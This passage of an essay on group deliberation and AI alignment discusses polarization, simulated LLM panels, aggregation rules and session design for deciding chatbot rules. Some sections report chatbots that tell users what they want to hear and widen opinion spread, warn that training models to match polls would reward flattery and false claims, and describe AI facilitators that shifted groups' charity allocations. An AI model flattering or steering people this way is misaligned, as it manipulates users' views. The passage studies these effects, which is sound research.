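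The researchers then had 746 Americans try three methods. Participants either joined a discussion with four agents, had an agent represent them, or gave their views to a single model that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for the single model. People generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately.

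These checks show that people found the process acceptable, but they cannot establish whether the agents reached the conclusions people would have reached by talking to one another, because no group consisted only of people. Even the direct discussions had one person among four agents, which makes them closer to conversations between people and models than to a human workshop.

Participants also revised their own budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part directly and 13.9 after being represented. Some of this change is probably drift, which the study could not measure because no comparison group simply filled in the budget twice. Drift should affect both figures, so the difference between them is better evidence, and it suggests that taking part directly changed people's views slightly more. The researchers did not report whether people moved toward the extreme they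 already favoured.

An agent argues for the views a person held before the discussion. This protects the person from pressure to conform, but the person is not there to reconsider when another participant makes a good point. The resulting policy is closer to a bargain between initial opinions than to what people would think after deliberation.

### Calibrating a simulation against people

Running a simulation more often makes its average more precise but no more realistic. Increasing Liu and colleagues' polarization experiment from 24 runs to a thousand would cut the standard error from about 0.11 to 0.02. But one wording of the personas produced an average shift of −0.44, compared with −0.09 across all wordings. Some of that gap may be chance, because each wording appeared in only some of the runs. If the gap is real, more runs would not show which wording better describes people.

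Researchers can find out whether simulated groups shift as human groups do only by comparing the two. They could give each agent the initial rating of a real participant, run the discussion many times, and compare the changes in mean and spread with those in the human group. They would also need to subtract the drift that occurs without discussion, using solo agents for the simulated groups and people who only take the survey for the human ones.

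A correction that works for one question may fail on another. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated groups, the variance on the risky policy was 0.036 too high. Subtracting that error from the simulated variance of 0.012 for the trade proposal would give −0.024, but variance cannot be negative. A correction can also become outdated. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce an earlier echo-chamber simulation and warns that exact agreement is unlikely, partly because the models that companies provide online change over time.

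The simulation may add little once researchers have human data. Zhu and colleagues used a quarter of the human answers to estimate the effects in individual versions of the foreign-policy experiments. The average error was 0.086 with those answers alone and 0.085 with the models' predictions added.

Simulations are more useful for suggesting what to test. GPT's behaviour, for example, raises the possibility that people who commit to a private rating before a discussion are harder to sway than people who hear others first. An organiser could test this by asking a random half of human groups for ratings beforehand and comparing the two halves' final answers.

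## When a changed answer is a distorted one, and what an AI should be aligned to

Experiments and simulations can measure how far discussion moves people's answers, but they can't show whether the new answers are worse. In the example of the five people and the chatbot rule, average support rose from 0.64 to 0.76. Someone who takes 0.64 as the group's real view will call the change a distortion, while someone who thinks the group had never properly considered the rule may call it progress. To settle the matter, these two would have to agree on a standard for judging the answers.

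### The answer before discussion

The simplest standard is what people said privately before the group met. An organiser can observe it, and the group has not yet had a chance to influence it. Sunstein (2000) gives this standard some support, arguing that if a group shifts because its members heard a skewed set of arguments, the result may be far worse than the median of their earlier judgments.

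But private answers already reflect the centrifugal forces that Luskin and colleagues describe, including years of conversation with similar people. An organiser who treats a survey of those answers as uncontaminated preserves the effects of earlier conversations that nobody designed to be fair.

Low expectations can also distort what people say they want. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares several things an AI system might follow, including people's instructions, preferences, interests and moral values. He objects to relying on the preferences people reveal through their behaviour, partly because people adapt to their circumstances. Someone who has had few opportunities may want less because they have come to believe they can't hope for more. The same could be true of survey answers. People who have only ever had curt treatment from a benefits office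 might rate a curt benefits chatbot as acceptable. If they changed their minds after an hour of comparing experiences, their first answer would be the distorted one.

This standard is also no use for people who start without an opinion, as many participants in Meta's 2023 forum did on some chatbot questions.

### The answer after full consideration

Luskin and colleagues count a change as a distortion if it takes people away from their full-consideration attitude. By definition, this is the attitude that best fits a person's own values and interests. They measure how appropriate someone's current attitude is by its closeness to that ideal:

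α = 1 − |A − A*|

where A is the current attitude and A* is the full-consideration attitude, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

A group's average can improve by this standard while every member does worse. Suppose that on full consideration one person would rate a rule at 0.9 and another at 0.3. They start at 1.0 and 0.4, talk it over and both settle on 0.6. The average falls from 0.7 to 0.6, which is where full consideration would put it. But each person's α falls from 0.9 to 0.7, because they have compromised on a rating that neither would hold on full consideration. The standard deviation also falls to zero, when full consideration would have left it at 0.3, which is why the researchers consider the spread as well as the mean.

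Nobody can observe A*, so two people who disagree about whether a group learned or conformed can each assume an A* that would make them right. The standard clarifies what they disagree about, but they can't use it to determine who is correct.

A developer who could measure A* perfectly would still have to decide what to build. Gabriel points out, following the philosopher David Hume, that a rational and fully informed person can still want to harm others. So even if full consideration shows that a view is really someone's own, an AI system may not have a good reason to act on it.

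### Preferences that people form while answering

Both standards assume that a person already holds a value that discussion can reveal or distort. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on that assumption with gambling experiments that began in the 1970s. They offered people one bet with a good chance of a modest prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had arrived with a settled preference, they should have favored the same bet both times. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that the form of the question affects the result.

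Jasper Kenter and colleagues developed a related account, mainly for environmental decisions. In their model of deliberative value formation, people bring broad principles to a discussion and work out together what those principles imply for a particular choice. A panel considering what a software agent may do without permission might bring firm views about privacy and responsibility but none about agents. The discussion would then create the specific value, so there would be no earlier version to distort.

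Taken alone, this view is too permissive. If a lobbyist wrote the briefing and chose the guests, the participants would still be constructing their preferences, but most people would want to call the result distorted. Anyone who holds the view therefore needs a way to tell good construction from bad, such as checking whether participants had a fair range of material.

People also seem to construct some preferences on the spot more than others. In the Finnish experiment on the Swedish language, agreement with broad principles hardly changed, while opinions on a topical school policy did. This result fits Kenter and colleagues' distinction, though it covers only one issue. It also suggests a more modest test of distortion, whether a person's specific answer still serves the principles they arrived with. Suppose someone who values voters' independence leaves a workshop in favour of chatbots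 that recommend parties. They have either found a surprising argument or lost track of what they cared about, and an organiser can at least ask them which it was.

### A fair process, whatever the result

Gabriel doubts that developers should look for the correct moral theory. Every existing theory has implausible implications in some cases or leaves too much open. Even if someone found the right one, they could not persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different values. Building it into powerful AI would mean imposing it on people who don't accept it. He proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles instead. By this standard, even a large shift in a group's answers is not a distortion if the process was fair.

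Sunstein shows that equals who sincerely want the truth can still polarize if they know too few opposing arguments, like the four people who pooled their arguments. A fair process therefore needs a fair range of arguments as well as fairness between participants, and someone has to decide what that range includes.

Sunstein recognises that an organiser needs to understand an issue well to choose which views a group should hear, and that an organiser who already understands it that well may not need the group. He answers that we can often tell which views are reasonable without knowing which is right. For example, a group discussing affirmative action doesn't need to hear from someone who wants to restore slavery. The boundary between reasonable and unreasonable views is less familiar with AI. Organisers could easily disagree about whether to include the case for letting a companion chatbot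 pass as human, and each would consider their own choice balanced.

A further test depends less on the organiser. Gabriel, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, suggests that people should continue to endorse a principle once they have seen it in practice. A group might support a rule that an agent must always ask permission, then abandon it after a week of constant interruptions. Such experience can show that a rule works less well than it sounded in discussion. The test is less helpful for rules about rare disasters, which most people will never see in operation.

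### The case for protected groups

The political theorist Nancy Fraser argues that members of subordinated groups need places to talk among themselves, as well as the mixed groups that people often assume a fair process requires. She calls these places *subaltern counterpublics*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Nancy Fraser* (2016) quotes a definition in which members use them to "formulate oppositional interpretations of their identities, interests, and needs". Members may not know what they want from an institution until they find out that others share their experience of it.

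In a passage that Anti-Democracy Agenda (2010) reproduces, Fraser accepts that some such groups are antidemocratic and that even well-meaning ones can exclude people. But she argues that because these groups form in response to exclusion elsewhere, they widen the range of things a society discusses.

Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, reaches a similar position by thinking about power. In *Using Power Fighting Power* (1994), she sets out the ideal that threats and force should not interfere with the better argument. Real discussions fall short of this ideal, so she wants people with less power to have protected enclaves where they can develop their ideas.

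*Deliberative democracy and inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) applies this argument to organised forums. It cites evidence that people with more education and status speak more in mixed settings, as well as critics who warn that demanding consensus can silence difficult disagreements and that dominant groups tend to define the common good in their own terms. Treating all polarization among disempowered people as a fault would favour whatever the majority already considers moderate. For example, abolishing slavery was an extreme position in the United States in the early 1800s.

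On this view, the mixed group may be the one that distorts. Suppose members of a disadvantaged community would, on full consideration, give a rule an average rating of 0.80, and that they gave these answers in three settings:

| | Average rating | P | Distance from full consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private survey | 0.60 | – | 0.20 |
| After a mixed group | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| After a protected group | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.05 |

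An organiser who treated polarization as the warning sign would discard the best of these answers. But if the same people would average 0.50 on full consideration, the protected group would have moved them furthest from that average. The example shows that the defence of protected groups could be right, and that we can't use P to tell when it is.

In the Deliberative Polls, views moved almost not at all on average toward those of richer, male or better-educated members, which is some evidence that mixed groups don't routinely distort members' answers. But that measure compares ratings, so it would miss arguments that people kept to themselves or rules that nobody felt able to propose. Protected groups don't remove inequality either, since more advantaged participants still talked more in the like-minded groups that Himmelroos and colleagues studied.

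### A panel of people without broadband

Karpowitz and colleagues tested their proposal in Silicon Valley in 2006, when local governments were planning a wireless broadband network. They recruited 12 people from groups least likely to have broadband at home, including low-income, older and disabled people. Over three weekends the panel studied a briefing paper, questioned 11 experts and worked with a facilitator to agree on recommendations. Another 15 people only answered surveys.

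None of the panelists could correctly rank the United States for broadband access beforehand, but three quarters could a month afterwards, while the comparison group barely changed. Panelists also became less inclined to think that most people are too selfish to agree on the common good.

They also became more aware of their differences. After the first weekend, many could not name anything the group disagreed about, but by the end all 12 could. They argued at length about free broadband for poor households. Some members saw it as essential, while others feared that people would not value a free service or that it would be second-rate. They compromised on a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price service. People who can easily afford broadband might never have raised the worry about a second-rate service.

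This is encouraging evidence that disadvantaged people can deliberate well on their own, but it comes from a single group of 12. Noticing disagreement is also different from avoiding polarization, which the researchers could have tested more directly by comparing policy ratings before and after the discussion. The panel quickly agreed on the one yes-or-no question, whether governments should be involved at all. Polarization would have been most likely on that question, where a group with no internal opposition had the least to argue about.

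The panel was also not chosen for its opinions. Besides like-minded and same-identity groups, Karpowitz and colleagues describe enclaves whose members share a position in society, such as employers who depend on immigrant workers. Most of the case for protection concerns shared identity or position, while most of the evidence of polarization comes from groups that share a view, so an organiser can accept much of the case and much of the evidence. STELA grouped people by community so they could speak about harms they had in common, and the discussion did not require them to agree about chatbots.

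Sunstein is closer to these writers than his warnings might suggest. He accepts that low-status people are often quiet in mixed company, and that protected discussion helped make feminism and the civil rights movement possible. He adds that it also helped hate groups, and that nobody can say in the abstract whether an enclave will do good or harm. He thinks the serious danger is isolation, so he would keep such groups but make sure their members also meet people who disagree. Karpowitz and colleagues likewise want contact with outsiders before and after the protected discussion. They and Sunstein still differ, mostly over whether to worry more that bad ideas will grow unchallenged or that good ones will never be heard.

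### Using poll results to judge chatbots

Developers face a similar problem when a chatbot changes its users' minds, because influence can inform people or manipulate them. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose using Deliberative Polls to help tell the difference. They regard the polls as a legitimate way for people to change their views, so they check whether conversations with chatbots move opinion in the same direction as the polls do. This applies the fair-process standard without anyone having to decide which policies are right.

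They took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects from taxes to how chatbots should behave. Each of 4,088 people talked with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and rated the proposals before and after. Three quarters discussed a topic from the polls, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

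Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the policy conversations, but the researchers found no such relationship in the travel group. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate and less enjoyable than most of the others.

The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on the 0-to-10 scale after the conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed after the conversations, but had narrowed by 0.31 in the polls. The rise in standard deviation is less certain than the headline result, because its difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

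Averages can match while the effects on individuals are opposite. Suppose half of a population rates a proposal at 3 and half at 7:

| | Lower half | Upper half | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| After a poll | 4 | 6.5 | 5.25 | 1.25 |
| After talking to a chatbot | 2.5 | 8 | 5.25 | 2.75 |

The mean rises by 0.25 in both cases, but people's views move closer together after the poll and further apart after talking to the chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because models tell users what they want to hear more than a person with opposing views would, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, talking to an agreeable chatbot would be rather like joining a like-minded group with one other member.

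The researchers warn developers against training models to match the polls. A model could produce the same shifts by quite different means, so matching them would not show that it had given people good reasons. A model might also do better than a poll, for example by supplying a fact that the briefing left out, and developers would then be penalising it for informing people. Rewarding the polls' shifts directly would also reward whatever persuaded people to move that way, including flattery and false claims.

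Poll results are also an imperfect standard. Experts still choose what goes into the briefings, and results go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. If Fraser is right, a poll in mixed groups may also have missed what disadvantaged people would say elsewhere.

### How the aggregation rule transmits a shift

Whichever answers a developer collects, someone has to combine them into a single decision, and the rule for combining them can amplify or hide a shift. Konya and colleagues acknowledge the need for such a rule but don't say which one is right. There may be no neutral choice, because, as Gabriel explains, economists have proved that any method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking must violate at least one condition that seems reasonable.

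When two communities of equal size discuss the same principle separately, one rule for combining their votes is to pool them all. Another is to multiply the two approval rates, so that a principle scores well only if both communities support it.

| | Community A | Community B | Pooled approval | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| After discussion | 80% | 25% | 52.5% | 0.20 |

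The communities have moved far apart, but pooled approval stays exactly where it was because the two shifts cancel. The product falls by about a quarter. In general, if average approval is m and each community is a distance d from it, then

product = (m + d)(m − d) = m² − d²

so the score falls whenever the communities move apart around the same average.

This can change which principle a model follows. Suppose a rival principle has 48% approval in both communities before and after discussion, so its product is about 0.23. The original principle wins both times under pooling. Under the product rule, it wins before discussion, with 0.27, but loses afterwards, with 0.20. The separate discussions in the two communities would therefore lead a developer using the product rule to train on a different principle.

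Pooling hides the shift only because the communities are the same size. If A had 70% of the people, pooled approval would rise from 55.5% to 63.5% after discussion, because the larger community's shift would count for more. The product rule, in turn, magnifies shifts in the same direction. If approval went from 60% to 80% in one community and from 70% to 85% in the other, pooled approval would rise by about a quarter, from 65% to 82.5%, but the product would rise by more than 60%, from 0.42 to 0.68. A slanted briefing given to both communities could cause those shifts, and under the product rule the result would look like unusually broad agreement.

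Whether a rule should respond to a shift depends on why the shift happened. If A and B learned through discussion that the principle would affect them very differently, the lower product correctly reflects a real conflict. If each only heard its own side repeated, the rule has penalised the principle because of how the organiser ran the sessions.

### Choosing what to align to

Answers given before discussion have the advantage of resembling the views of the people who will use the system, most of whom will never attend a workshop. Karpowitz and colleagues note that when a forum recruits people to represent a community, the more those people learn, the less they may think like that community. A developer who follows the answers given after discussion may give users rules that they would accept only after a weekend of study.

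Later answers are still the better guide if the session gave people information or arguments they had lacked. In Meta's 2023 forum, for example, support for the secret use of past chats fell. If people had not realised how much a chatbot could infer from old chats, a developer would be wrong to rely on what they said before they knew. If they mainly became alarmed because others were, the earlier answers deserve more weight. A developer can reasonably prefer the later answers when a group has heard a serious opposing case and be wary of them when it has not. For a like-minded group with no briefing, that usually means treating the later answers as evidence of which arguments appeal to the group, not as a measurement of its values.

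Neither the answers people give before discussion nor those they give after it should alone decide what an AI is aligned to. People can hold unjust preferences at both points, so Gabriel favours principles that combine people's wishes with limits on what an AI system may do. He considers human rights a promising source of such limits because people from different moral traditions already support them for their own reasons. Human rights leave many questions open, including most questions about a chatbot's tone or memory.

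A developer could also keep the whole distribution of answers instead of averaging them. Konya and colleagues imagine a table that records every person's judgment of each possible future. In the two-community example, this table would show the split that pooled approval hides. It would also let a chatbot present several views on a disputed question in proportion to their support. But some decisions have only one outcome. An agent either sends an email without asking or it doesn't, so the developer eventually has to choose an aggregation rule. Keeping the distribution also doesn't protect it from the effects of discussion, because homogenization removes dissenting views before anyone records them.

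The reasons behind people's choices may be the most informative thing to collect. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a choice reveals without them. In one example, a user types a sentence containing two invented words, and an annotator prefers the longer of two polite replies. The annotator dislikes the shorter one because it asks the user to rephrase "in English", which seems dismissive. A developer who saw only the choice might conclude that the annotator likes detail and train the model to write longer replies, which would not address the annotator's objection.

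Their method uses a language model to turn people's written reasons into general principles. It groups similar principles and summarises each group, then selects the highest-scoring ones for a constitution. They also include people's general statements about how AI should behave, because people reacting to particular replies seldom mention dangers that a model already avoids. They group these statements in a way that keeps people with different values represented. Survey participants strongly preferred the resulting constitution to one that a model had inferred from choices alone, though models trained on the two performed about equally on standard benchmarks.

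Reasons help most when a system meets a case nobody discussed. Suppose two people both give the rule against recommending political parties a rating of 0.8. One worries that a chatbot could sway millions of voters at once, and the other that its information about the parties is out of date. If a new model has current information, only the first person's reason still applies. A developer who had only their ratings couldn't know this.

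Discussion can distort reasons too. Bell and colleagues used what people had written individually, so each reason was roughly one person's own. After a group discussion, five people may repeat the argument of whoever spoke best, and software that groups similar statements could count these as five independent judgments. People who gave in to the group may also offer its reasons as their own. But unlike a rating, a reason often contains a claim that someone can check. If a group's support for a rule rose because its members came to believe a chatbot secretly shares their conversations with employers, a developer can find out whether it does and go back to the group if it doesn't.

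## How session design can prevent, detect and correct distortion

Going back to a group to check its reasons takes time and money, so organisers would do better to limit distortion in the first session. They have little evidence to guide their choice of methods, because most studies compare whole events instead of changing one feature at a time. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge this gap but single out three features of Deliberative Polls that other formats often lack and that should limit social pressure: what organisers ask the group to do, whether members declare their positions along the way, and how organisers recruit people and put them into groups.

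### No verdict and no show of hands

If organisers ask a group for consensus, its members will try to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they value. Luskin and colleagues think even asking for an ordinary group decision gives people a reason to join whichever side seems to be winning.

They also suggest how this could turn convergence into polarization. Members with milder views than the group's average may hold them less firmly and so shift more than the others. For example, five people who rate a rule at 0.55, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 have an average rating of 0.70. If the two mildest supporters move up to 0.70 and nobody else moves, the average rises to 0.75.

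In Jachimowicz and Puppe's money experiment, requiring unanimity changed what like-minded selfish groups chose. Most groups voted unanimously even without the requirement, so it is safer not to ask for a group verdict. Organisers who need one can record it separately from individual votes. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how 38 residents of Winterthur divided 378,901 Swiss francs among cultural projects. The residents assessed projects in groups and also voted individually, and a "voting receipt" for each funded project showed how much of its support came from the group assessments and how much from the individual votes.

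Luskin and colleagues' second feature is a ban on votes, shows of hands and other statements of a final position during the discussion. People can still say what they think a policy would do. In a session on the chatbot rule, a participant could say "a recommendation could reach millions of voters" but not "I'm for the rule."

Some experimental evidence supports this. Brauer and colleagues varied how often each group member talked about an issue and heard others talk about it. Repeatedly expressing a view made people's attitudes more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. But in the US experiments that J-PAL summarised, making people's survey answers public had no effect on their opinions. Banning public votes takes almost no effort, so an organiser can reasonably do it anyway, but a ban won't stop people from repeating their views.

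### Who is in the room

Random sampling followed by random assignment makes each group a small sample of the population, with a similar range of views on average. Luskin and colleagues note that real samples aren't fully representative because some people are harder to recruit, including those with the least interest in the topic. For a session about chatbots, the hardest to recruit may be people who never use one. Payment and repeated invitations help.

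The best evidence that group composition matters comes from *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers* (2024). Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley randomly assigned supporters of Britain's two main parties to discuss a new immigration and asylum policy online, either in a same-party or a cross-party group. Views on the policy polarized more in the same-party groups. The J-PAL experiments found little effect of composition, so the effect probably depends on the topic and how organisers run the session.

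When nearly everyone agrees, random assignment leaves many groups without a dissenter. An organiser can use private ratings to spread dissenters out, but there may be too few for every group to have one. If 5% of people oppose a rule and groups have ten members, at least half the groups will have no one who opposes it. Those groups need another source for the opposing case.

Organisers should also be careful about how they explain an invitation. Khoban (2022), in *Social Difference and the Common Good*, points out that quotas bring different social groups into a discussion, but that knowing about the quotas also reminds participants of the groups they belong to. This may lead them to speak for a group instead of for themselves.

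### Briefings and discussion rules

The case for a balanced briefing is mostly theoretical. In the argument-pool example, a briefing that supplied the missing counterarguments left the group neutral instead of more extreme. In the Finnish immigration experiment, people learned the facts in the organisers' slide show and almost nothing else, so briefings do convey information. But none of the experiments described here compared balanced and one-sided briefings in like-minded groups. An organiser can at least ask people on both sides to check the text, then test whether participants can state the best argument against their own view.

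Rules enforced by a facilitator have more direct support, because the Swedish-language experiment randomly assigned like-minded groups to talk with or without them. The benefit was about 3% of the scale, and nobody knows which rules produced it.

### A like-minded session followed by a mixed one

Holding a like-minded session and then a mixed one might combine the benefits of both. People who find political disagreement difficult can work out what they think in a protected group, as Himmelroos and colleagues suggest, and then hear the other side. The experiments in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* give some reason to expect the second session to undo polarization, because opposing camps of similar size moved much closer together when they talked.

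However, those camps had not met separately beforehand. A like-minded session would give each side more arguments for its own view, and a mixed session might be too short to balance them. Suppose a supporter knows two arguments for a rule and one against, and the mixed session covers three new arguments on each side. The supporter leaves with five for and four against. If the supporter had already learned eight arguments for the rule in a like-minded session, including the three from the mixed session, only the three against would be new, and the supporter would leave with eight for and four against.

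The closest test of the sequence grouped people by gender instead of opinion. In Groningen, 36 students discussed university budget cuts for 15 minutes in a same-gender group and 15 minutes in a mixed one, in random order. In *Who is at the Table*, Lah (2025) found no significant difference in how much the two kinds of discussion strengthened people's attitudes. In *The Role of Group Composition in Shaping Perceived Influence in Citizen Assemblies*, Rielmann (2025) found that the order had no significant effect on how influential people felt. Both are bachelor's theses from the same experiment, which fell short of its planned 52 participants and could easily have missed a real effect.

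*Social identity and negotiation*, by Eggins, Haslam and Reynolds, reports two studies, with 104 and 195 people, on emphasising group identity before the sides in a negotiation meet. According to Rielmann, people who started in same-gender groups were more satisfied with the negotiation afterwards. That is a reason to try the sequence, but satisfaction does not show whether it distorted people's values. The Winterthur committee of 2024 always held its like-minded round first, so it could not test the order. An organiser who uses this sequence to prevent polarization is relying on a plausible theory that nobody has properly tested on like-minded groups.

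### AI that voices absent perspectives

When a group has no dissenters, a language model can supply some of the arguments that dissenters would make. Fulay and Roy built Empty Chair to do this. It transcribes the discussion and uses GPT-4o to generate descriptions of three imaginary people who are absent but would be affected by the decision. Participants read the descriptions and pick one person, and the tool shows what that person might disagree with and what they might think is missing.

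In the student assembly on campus sustainability, four groups of four or five talked for 30 minutes, then used the tool for another 30. One invented character was a local business owner worried about costs, and two groups later proposed questions for the expert panel about the effect on small businesses. Students chose not to take most of the tool's questions to the panel, and some found them too general or redundant. Students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had also taken part in other discussions that day, and there was no comparison group. The researchers did not ask any real business owners whether the character represented them fairly. One student worried that such tools could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

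In *Consensus or Diversity*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared an assistant that raised missing perspectives with one that looked for common ground. They based their characters on a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people. Sixteen students in four groups used both assistants, each for a 15-minute discussion of a different climate policy. Most groups became more moderate with the first assistant, while two of the four became more extreme with the second.

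Four groups are too few to show that the assistants caused the difference, and the researchers call the result descriptive. Every group had an assistant, so we also can't tell whether looking for common ground increased polarization or just failed to prevent it. The result is still a useful warning for organisers, because a summary of what a like-minded group agrees on repeats the group's own side of the argument.

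A simpler option is to collect written objections in the first private survey and have the facilitator read some aloud. Because real people would have written them, nobody would have to guess what an absent person thinks.

### AI-guided reflection before discussion

Session designers can also prepare each person before the group meets. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this on 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Participants read a neutral summary of a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and rated it. They then spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, writing alone or watching an unrelated video. The chatbot asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, without arguing for either side. The writing task covered the same questions. Participants then rated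 the policy again, discussed it with their group by text and rated it a third time.

| | Video | Writing alone | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 17.4% | 23.0% | 30.1% |
| Average change by the end, on a seven-point scale | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Fall in the gap between a group's most distant members during discussion | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than discussions after the video on an index of how well people justify their views and respect others'. They also scored higher than discussions after writing alone. The language model that did the scoring had also guided the reflection, so its scores may have been biased towards a style it had encouraged. The researchers checked those scores against another model's scores and human judgments.

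The improvement was concentrated in groups with members on both sides, where it was 0.38 standard deviations. The 88 like-minded groups had worse discussions overall, and the chatbot made no detectable difference to them. But with only about 29 of these groups in each condition, the study would have had roughly a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.38, so the chatbot may help like-minded groups too.

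Writing alone made people's views slightly more extreme than watching the video did (0.14 standard deviations, p = 0.041). The evidence is weak, because this was one of 18 exploratory comparisons, and about one of those would produce a p-value this low by chance. The result is still a reason not to assume that giving people time to think alone is harmless.

The timing of opinion change may be the most useful finding for AI projects. People changed their minds by about the same amount in all three conditions, but those who talked to the chatbot made more of the change before they met their group. A rating taken just before the group meets therefore records a view that the person has thought about and the group has not yet influenced. Opinions converged most in the groups with the best discussions (last row of the table), which is a reason for caution because convergence can remove dissent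 that an organiser wants to record.

### AI facilitators that change the outcome

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI as a live facilitator. Across two studies, 879 people in groups of three helped divide a real $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, then privately divided it again. The first study compared three models. The second, with 225 groups, compared no facilitator with two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarised the discussion, and the other stepped in when it detected problems such as premature agreement.

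The facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but there was little room for an increase because half the groups already scored above 91 out of 100 after their first discussion. Participants also knew that groups with more agreement would have more say over the money, which is the kind of demand for consensus that Luskin and colleagues warn about. Failing to raise consensus would not be a fault in a project meant to find out what people value.

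Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but the transcripts do not support that impression. People took slightly fewer turns with a facilitator (14 per round instead of 15), and turns were about as unevenly distributed as without one. In the first study, Gemini wrote 539 words per round on average, while the three people together wrote 116.

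The facilitators also seem to have changed where the money went. Compared with groups without a facilitator, groups with the facilitator that stepped in gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less, and groups with the one that summarised gave it 3.8 points less. An even split would give each charity 33% of the money, so the larger shift is about a sixth of that share. The researchers think the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them.

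This analysis was unplanned and needs more caution than the consensus result. Members of each group ended up in close agreement, so three allocations from one group carry little more information than one. If the correlation within groups was 0.9 and the test counted members separately, correcting for the correlation would weaken a result at p = 0.001 to about p = 0.05.

Even so, an assistant could distort a whole project in a way no single participant can, because any slant it has reaches every group, as with the Habermas Machine. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for AI-assisted deliberation but warn that language models lean toward Western cultural values, tend to tell people what they want to hear, and often underrepresent minority views in summaries. In a like-minded group, an agreeable assistant would add to the agreement already there.

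An organiser can detect whether the assistant influences participants' ratings by randomly leaving it out of half the groups and comparing the final private ratings. Asking participants whether they liked the assistant would not reveal this. Using a second model in some of the groups that have an assistant would show whether the effect is specific to one product.

### What each control arm separates

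Prevention will sometimes fail, so an organiser also needs to measure what the discussion did. The basic estimate is

effect of discussion = (change with discussion) − (change without discussion)

The meaning of this estimate depends on what the people without discussion did instead. Suppose an organiser randomly assigns people to four arms and records how far each person moves toward the side they started on, counting movement away from it as negative. The figures below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

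| Arm | Movement toward own side |
|---|---|
| Survey only | −0.03 |
| Briefing only | −0.05 |
| Briefing and like-minded discussion | +0.04 |
| Briefing and mixed discussion | −0.07 |

The survey-only control measures drift, including regression to the mean. Subtracting it from the briefing-only arm gives the effect of the briefing, −0.02. Subtracting the briefing-only arm from the like-minded arm gives the effect of like-minded discussion among people who have read the briefing, +0.09. The same subtraction for the mixed arm gives −0.02. The difference between the two discussion arms, 0.11, is the effect of who was in the group. An organiser with only the like-minded groups' before-and-after ratings would have estimated their polarization at 0.04, less than half the actual 0.09.

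None of these subtractions separates the effect of good arguments from that of social pressure. To do that, the organiser could add an arm in which people read a like-minded group's arguments without names or any sign of how many people agreed. If these readers' views change as much as the group's did, the arguments are enough to explain the shift. If their views hardly change, the group's presence probably mattered.

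Certainty questions need the same treatment, because people may become more certain just by answering twice. The organiser can ask how sure people are and what they would give up for the rule, for instance whether they would still want it if it also made the chatbot refuse to compare manifestos. Li and colleagues left certainty out of their first survey because the extra questions might have prompted people to reflect. If every arm answers the same questions, the effect of asking them is part of the drift, and the subtraction removes it.

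All of this depends on the arms containing similar people. In Meta's 2023 forum, German participants differed from their control group at the start, probably because far more of the people invited to the discussion did not attend. An online project can avoid much of this problem by assigning people to arms only after they log in for the session.

### Why one or two groups are not enough

The sample-size formula used for the Finnish experiments also shows how little one or two groups can reveal about a community. A community with 11 people in two sessions, about the size of those in STELA, has an average of 5.5 people per group. If the correlation between members' answers is 0.2, the design effect (the number by which to divide the sample) is

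1 + (5.5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.9

and 11 / 1.9 ≈ 5.8, so the data carry about as much information as six independent people. The 0.2 is an assumption. At 0.05 the answer would be about nine people, and at 0.5 it would be between three and four.

Larger groups can't solve this, because the effective sample size from k groups never exceeds k divided by the within-group correlation. If that correlation is 0.2, two groups always give an effective sample of fewer than ten people. The table shows the effective sample size for the same 60 people in different arrangements.

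| Arrangement of 60 people | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 groups of 15 | 3.8 | 16 |
| 6 groups of 10 | 2.8 | 21 |
| 12 groups of 5 | 1.8 | 33 |
| 20 groups of 3 | 1.4 | 43 |

Very small groups have a cost too, since three people bring fewer arguments than ten.

With only two groups, researchers also have almost no idea how much a third would differ. If support for a rule rises by 0.05 in one group and 0.15 in the other, the average rise is 0.10, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to +0.74.

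### A protocol for one chatbot rule

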